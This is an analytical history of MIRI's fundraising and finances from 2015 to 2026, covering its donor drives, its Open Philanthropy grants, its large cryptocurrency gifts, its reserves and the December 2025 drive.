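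## How MIRI's funding changed from 2015 to 2026

In 2013 MIRI received no grants, its largest gift was in cryptocurrency, and about half its money came from three people. Foundations began to support it in 2015, and by 2020 one foundation covered more than half of its budget. Cryptocurrency gifts also grew, reaching almost $20 million in 2021. MIRI still depended on a few donors, but most of them were new and gave far more.

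### Drives among individual supporters

MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors in its summer 2015 drive, the first after it dropped donation matching, according to MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015). This was a record for the institute and 58 percent more than it raised in summer 2013.

The 2016 drive raised $589,248 from 251 donors, against a goal of $750,000. Giving was slow until the final week, when the total nearly doubled. MIRI guessed in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. That may have been right, since MIRI (2016) reported on 22 December that gifts in November and December had made up the shortfall of about $160,000. But the institute spent $1.76 million that year, about three times what the drive had raised, so it could not grow much on drives of this size.

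MIRI's December 2017 fundraising drive raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) lists the largest gifts. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $763,970, and Christian Calderon gave $367,575. Three professional poker players added $300,000 in matching funds, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $100,000 and Marius van Voorden gave $59,251. The remaining donations came to about $914,000, 55 percent more than the whole 2016 drive, so support from other donors was growing too, but much more slowly than the total.

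### Grants from Open Philanthropy

MIRI's first large grant came in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing $10 million among dozens of research groups. MIRI's largest institutional funder was Open Philanthropy, a joint initiative of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its executive director was Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI in 2012.

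In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It asked eight academics to review MIRI's technical work, and their reviews were mostly negative. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress and, tentatively, that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy might support. It gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) called many of the criticisms reasonable but replied that two of the papers under review had led directly to a more important result, logical induction, which is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

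In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher whom it rated highly had given logical induction a very positive review. Its advisers' views as a whole still left it sceptical, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). However, it now saw a stronger case that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

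Open Philanthropy intended the $1.25 million a year to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and it made the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. It usually avoided providing more than half of any organisation's funding, because that would leave the organisation "fragile". MIRI had faced the same problem of dependence on its largest donors in 2013, but this time the funder was trying to limit it.

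The limit did not last. MIRI had conservatively estimated its future spending at about $2.5 million a year, but it spent $3.7 million in 2018 and $6.1 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2,652,500 over two years, and in April 2020 it awarded another $7,703,750, also over two years. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of both the budgets that MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021 and its actual spending in those years. Open Philanthropy saw much the same arguments for and against the 2020 grant as before, and let a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

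A foundation grant protected MIRI from the loss of an individual donor. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to supply $1.46 million of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him but found the money elsewhere, so MIRI received the same amount. Smaller grants were less predictable. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000 that year, half of what MIRI had expected.

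### Cryptocurrency gifts in 2017 and 2021

MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) announced that an Ethereum investor had unexpectedly given MIRI $1.01 million on 30 May 2017. In that December's fundraiser, 66 percent of the money came in cryptocurrency. The investor's gift, Buterin's gift and Open Philanthropy's first payment of $1.25 million together made up about 52 percent of MIRI's contributions for 2017, almost the same share as the top three donors gave in 2013.

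The 2021 gifts were much larger. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported that an anonymous investor had given 3,001 MKR, tokens used to govern the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, the currency of Ethereum, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts came to almost $20 million, or 77 percent of the year's contributions.

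The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the money each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. This gave MIRI five years of income it could count on, which it had never had from a large individual donor.

MIRI also took less risk with the donated coins than it had with McCaleb's XRP, much of which it had kept as an investment. It recorded a loss of $495,133 on assets it sold in 2021. Even if the donated coins accounted for the entire loss, they would have lost only about 2.5 percent of their value. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*, its cryptocurrency was worth $196,385 at the end of 2025, less than 2 percent of its financial assets. Nearly all of it was in lumens, the currency of McCaleb's Stellar network.

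MIRI has noticed that donors who hold cryptocurrency give more in boom years, so a slump can reduce new gifts even if MIRI sells its coins quickly.

The identity of the largest donor is unclear. In its 2021 post, MIRI described the person who gave the MKR as the investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017. But its current list of major donors attributes the 2017 gift to someone else and a 2018 gift to the 2021 donor. MIRI puts the 2021 donor first on that list, ahead of Open Philanthropy.

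### Six years without a drive

MIRI held no formal fundraising drive between 2019 and December 2025, and its income varied greatly over this period. The figures up to 2024 come from the Form 990 data published by ProPublica, and those for 2025 from the audited accounts. The last column is calculated by dividing net assets by that year's expenses.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions and grants | Expenses | Net assets at year-end | Years of expenses covered |
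|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.66M | $1.58M | $1.65M | $2.26M | 1.4 |
| 2016 | $2.36M | $2.28M | $1.76M | $3.10M | 1.8 |
| 2017 | $5.94M | $5.85M | $2.12M | $7.65M | 3.6 |
| 2018 | $5.71M | $5.52M | $3.66M | $8.91M | 2.4 |
| 2019 | $4.76M | $4.55M | $6.05M | $8.62M | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7.84M | $7.63M | $7.72M | $9.56M | 1.2 |
| 2021 | $25.56M | $25.77M | $6.81M | $29.61M | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $1.91M | $1.60M | $5.33M | $23.76M | 4.5 |
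| 2023 | $1.86M | $1.20M | $6.88M | $19.66M | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $1.53M | $0.60M | $6.51M | $15.24M | 2.3 |
| 2025 | $4.58M | $2.29M | $7.66M | $12.37M | 1.6 |

The fall in contributions after 2021 looks steeper than it was, because MIRI recorded the whole MKR gift in 2021 but could spend only part of it each year. Spreading the gift over the years in which MIRI could use it gives contributions of $12.7 million in 2021, $4.1 million in 2022, $3.7 million in 2023 and $3.1 million in 2024. Contributions were still well below expenses in each year from 2022 to 2024.

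From 2022 to 2024, MIRI spent $18.7 million, and new contributions covered only 18 percent of it. The annual instalments of the MKR gift could cover another 40 percent, and the rest had to come mainly from other reserves and investment income. MIRI had cut back its technical research from late 2020 while it reconsidered its strategy, which kept spending down for a time.

In 2023 MIRI began moving towards communications and policy work. It had concluded that technical research was going too slowly to prevent disaster, and that governments needed to halt the race to build superintelligent AI. It planned a fundraiser for 2024 to support this work, but cancelled the fundraiser. MIRI (2024) explained that it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and that it generally aimed for at least two years of reserves. It had spent less than planned, and its stocks and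 bonds had done well. MIRI earned $1.42 million from its investments in 2024, more than twice what it received from donors.

These reserves gave MIRI time to change its work without first persuading donors. But during those years it learned little about whether its old supporters would fund the new strategy. MIRI acknowledged this in 2024 and asked people to give or express interest, partly to find out. Contributions had fallen every year since 2021, but this does not show that donors disliked the new direction. They may have given less because MIRI was not asking for money or because they knew it had plenty.

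### The December 2025 drive

By late 2025, MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million left. Its central budget estimate for 2026 was $8 million, so it needed $16 million to hold two years of reserves. MIRI (2025) therefore set a goal of $6 million, with a stretch goal of $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations one for one.

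Unlike in 2013, MIRI told donors it would receive the matching money only if they gave enough to claim it. Karnofsky's objection to matching therefore applied less to this offer, although the fund might still have supported MIRI in some other way.

Donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the full match and bring the total to $3,402,437, or 57 percent of the goal. Only $514,853 of this came in by Christmas Eve. Donors gave the other $1,287,584 from 25 December onwards, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. MIRI wrote in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that many donors had rallied to secure the match. But the 2016 drive also finished with a rush without such a match, and many people give to charity at the end of December anyway.

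MIRI called its 2025 fundraising result its strongest ever, which is true only if matching funds are included. Without them, it raised about $2.2 million in the December 2017 drive and $1.8 million in 2025. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced giving.

The number of donors had hardly changed either, at about 350 compared with 358 in 2017, even though MIRI was far better known by 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a *New York Times* bestseller about the danger of superintelligent AI. Millions of people had watched their interviews, but few of them became donors. MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, so book income did not pay for the campaign.

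Of the 350 donors, 195 were new and gave 38 percent of the money, while the 155 returning donors gave the other 62 percent. If those shares exclude the match, new donors gave about $3,500 each on average and returning donors about $7,200. MIRI had kept a core of supporters through a major change of strategy and six years without a fundraising drive. This does not mean that most earlier donors approved of the change, since MIRI did not report how many of them gave nothing.

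MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of the money, but in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. These two gifts made up about 79 percent of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the drive and the two donors, and Moskovitz's gift alone made up 61 percent. The two donors gave about seven times as much as the drive's 350 donors.

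The gift from Moskovitz also makes MIRI's funding less diverse than a list of donors suggests. Open Philanthropy, whose funds came mainly from Moskovitz, had given MIRI $15.9 million by April 2026. Including his gift, up to $25.9 million of MIRI's funding came from him, although other people paid for part of the 2020 grant.

MIRI wrote that the drive and the later gifts had "roughly tripled" its reserves. By its own figures, the additional $16.3 million would bring the expected $10 million to $26.3 million, about 2.6 times as much. That would last just over three years at the annual budget of $8 million. The 2025 accounts include only $818,454 in grants, so they cannot include the full $1.6 million match. If MIRI records the match and the two later gifts in 2026, its income will rise by at least $14.5 million, and it may fall sharply again in 2027. In early November 2026, none of the six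 newest posts on MIRI's blog announced another drive or large gift.

### Which donors from 2013 stayed

MIRI still lists Tallinn and McCaleb as recent supporters, meaning that each has given at least $500 in the past five years. Tallinn's lifetime total is $1,631,447, including matching funds that his gifts attracted. McCaleb has given at most about $143,000 beyond his 2013 and 2014 gifts, and he is no longer one of the few people who pay for most of MIRI's work.

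Two other backers of the summer 2013 match, Merritt and Schwall, are also recent supporters and have given totals of $750,000 and $573,730, respectively. Schwall gave at least about $5,000 in the 2025 drive. MIRI lists the fourth backer, Andreev, as a past contributor, along with Hoffman and LaVictoire, who made the closing donations in the two 2013 drives.

The Thiel Foundation is now a past contributor too, with a lifetime total of $1,627,000. MIRI does not explain why the foundation's support ended. A gift the size of the foundation's 2013 contribution would have covered only about 3 percent of MIRI's spending in 2025.
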